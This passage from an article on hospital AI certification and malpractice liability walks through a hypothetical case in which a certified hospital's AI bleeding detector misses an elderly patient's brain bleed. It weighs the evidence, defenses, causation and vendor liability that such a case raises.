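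By that reasoning, a patient's lawyer could cite the AI standards even against a hospital that never applied for certification. Law firms seem to have this possibility in mind. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues call the 2025 guidance non-binding but suggest that health care organizations consider tracking the "evolving industry consensus."

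One certified network does not yet amount to a consensus, and a court would also have to choose among several programs with different requirements. The Joint Commission's requirements are flexible enough that two hospitals could comply in very different ways. If dozens of large systems become certified, a big hospital without an AI inventory will have trouble explaining why. A clinic in Oklahoma with only one AI tool would have a better excuse for lacking a formal program, though perhaps not for failing to check that tool.

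### A patient harmed at a certified hospital

No court appears to have ruled on either AI approval, but a certificate might come up in a negligence case. Suppose a 78-year-old woman falls at home and has a CT scan at 2 a.m. at a certified hospital. The hospital's AI bleeding detector moves the scans it flags to the front of the radiologist's queue. It misses her bleed, so the radiologist doesn't read her scan for three hours, and she suffers brain damage. She sues the hospital.

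Her lawyer would want the records behind the certificate. Suppose they show that the hospital rated the detector as high risk, tested it on 100 past bleeds, and found that it missed 4 of the 10 in patients aged 75 or over, but kept using it with no extra check for those patients. The certification process would then have helped produce the best evidence against the hospital, because the records show that someone knew about the problem. If the hospital had never looked at the detector's results by age, the lawyer could point out that reducing bias is one of the five areas the hospital was certified in.

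The hospital's publicity could also hurt it. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) told patients that it evaluates and monitors its AI tools for safety, performance and bias. If the hypothetical hospital had made the same statement, its staff would have to explain under oath what that monitoring involved.

SEAK, which trains expert witnesses, notes that lawyers can also use accreditation standards on leadership to identify additional defendants, such as managers. AI governance standards encourage hospitals to put a particular person in charge of each tool, which is good for safety but also makes that person an obvious first witness for a patient's lawyer.

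The hospital would present the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, because an outside reviewer had examined and approved its policies, training and monitoring. SEAK describes the same approach in a nursing home's defense, where an expert used accreditation standards and Medicare's conditions to show that the home had met the standard of care. But the reviewer may have traced a different product and never looked at the bleeding detector, which would weaken the argument.

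A better defense would be a record of what the hospital did about the four missed bleeds. The hospital might have decided that ten patients were too few to judge by, started collecting more cases with other hospitals, and told its radiologists to read every older patient's scan within an hour in the meantime. If the radiologist ignored that instruction on a busy night, the hospital might still have to pay for an employee's mistake, but it could use the record to show that its oversight of the software was sound, and the record would be equally good evidence without a certificate.

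The hospital might also try to keep the Joint Commission's standards from the jury. Relias Media's *Joint Commission standards cited by lawyer?* lists the usual objections, that the standards are hearsay from a private organization and are too general to apply without expert explanation. Some courts have excluded references to them. But a hospital that called the standards too vague to judge it by could hardly cite its compliance with them as evidence in its favor. State laws protecting internal quality reviews might also keep some of the records from the patient, depending on the state and why the hospital created them.

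Even if the woman proves carelessness, she must also show that it caused her injury. The hospital could argue that her scan would have waited in a queue even without the software. The strength of that argument depends on how long scans waited before the hospital used it. If radiologists read night scans in order of arrival, usually within an hour, the software made her wait longer by sending other patients ahead of her. If the usual wait was already three hours, the software failed to help her but may not have harmed her.

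The software company could share the blame. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health care organizations. The framework is a proposal, not law. It targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer such as a hospital pay for claims over the vendor's product, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Hackensack Meridian's reviewer asked to see a vendor contract, and a reviewer who looked for this clause could warn a hospital before a patient was hurt.
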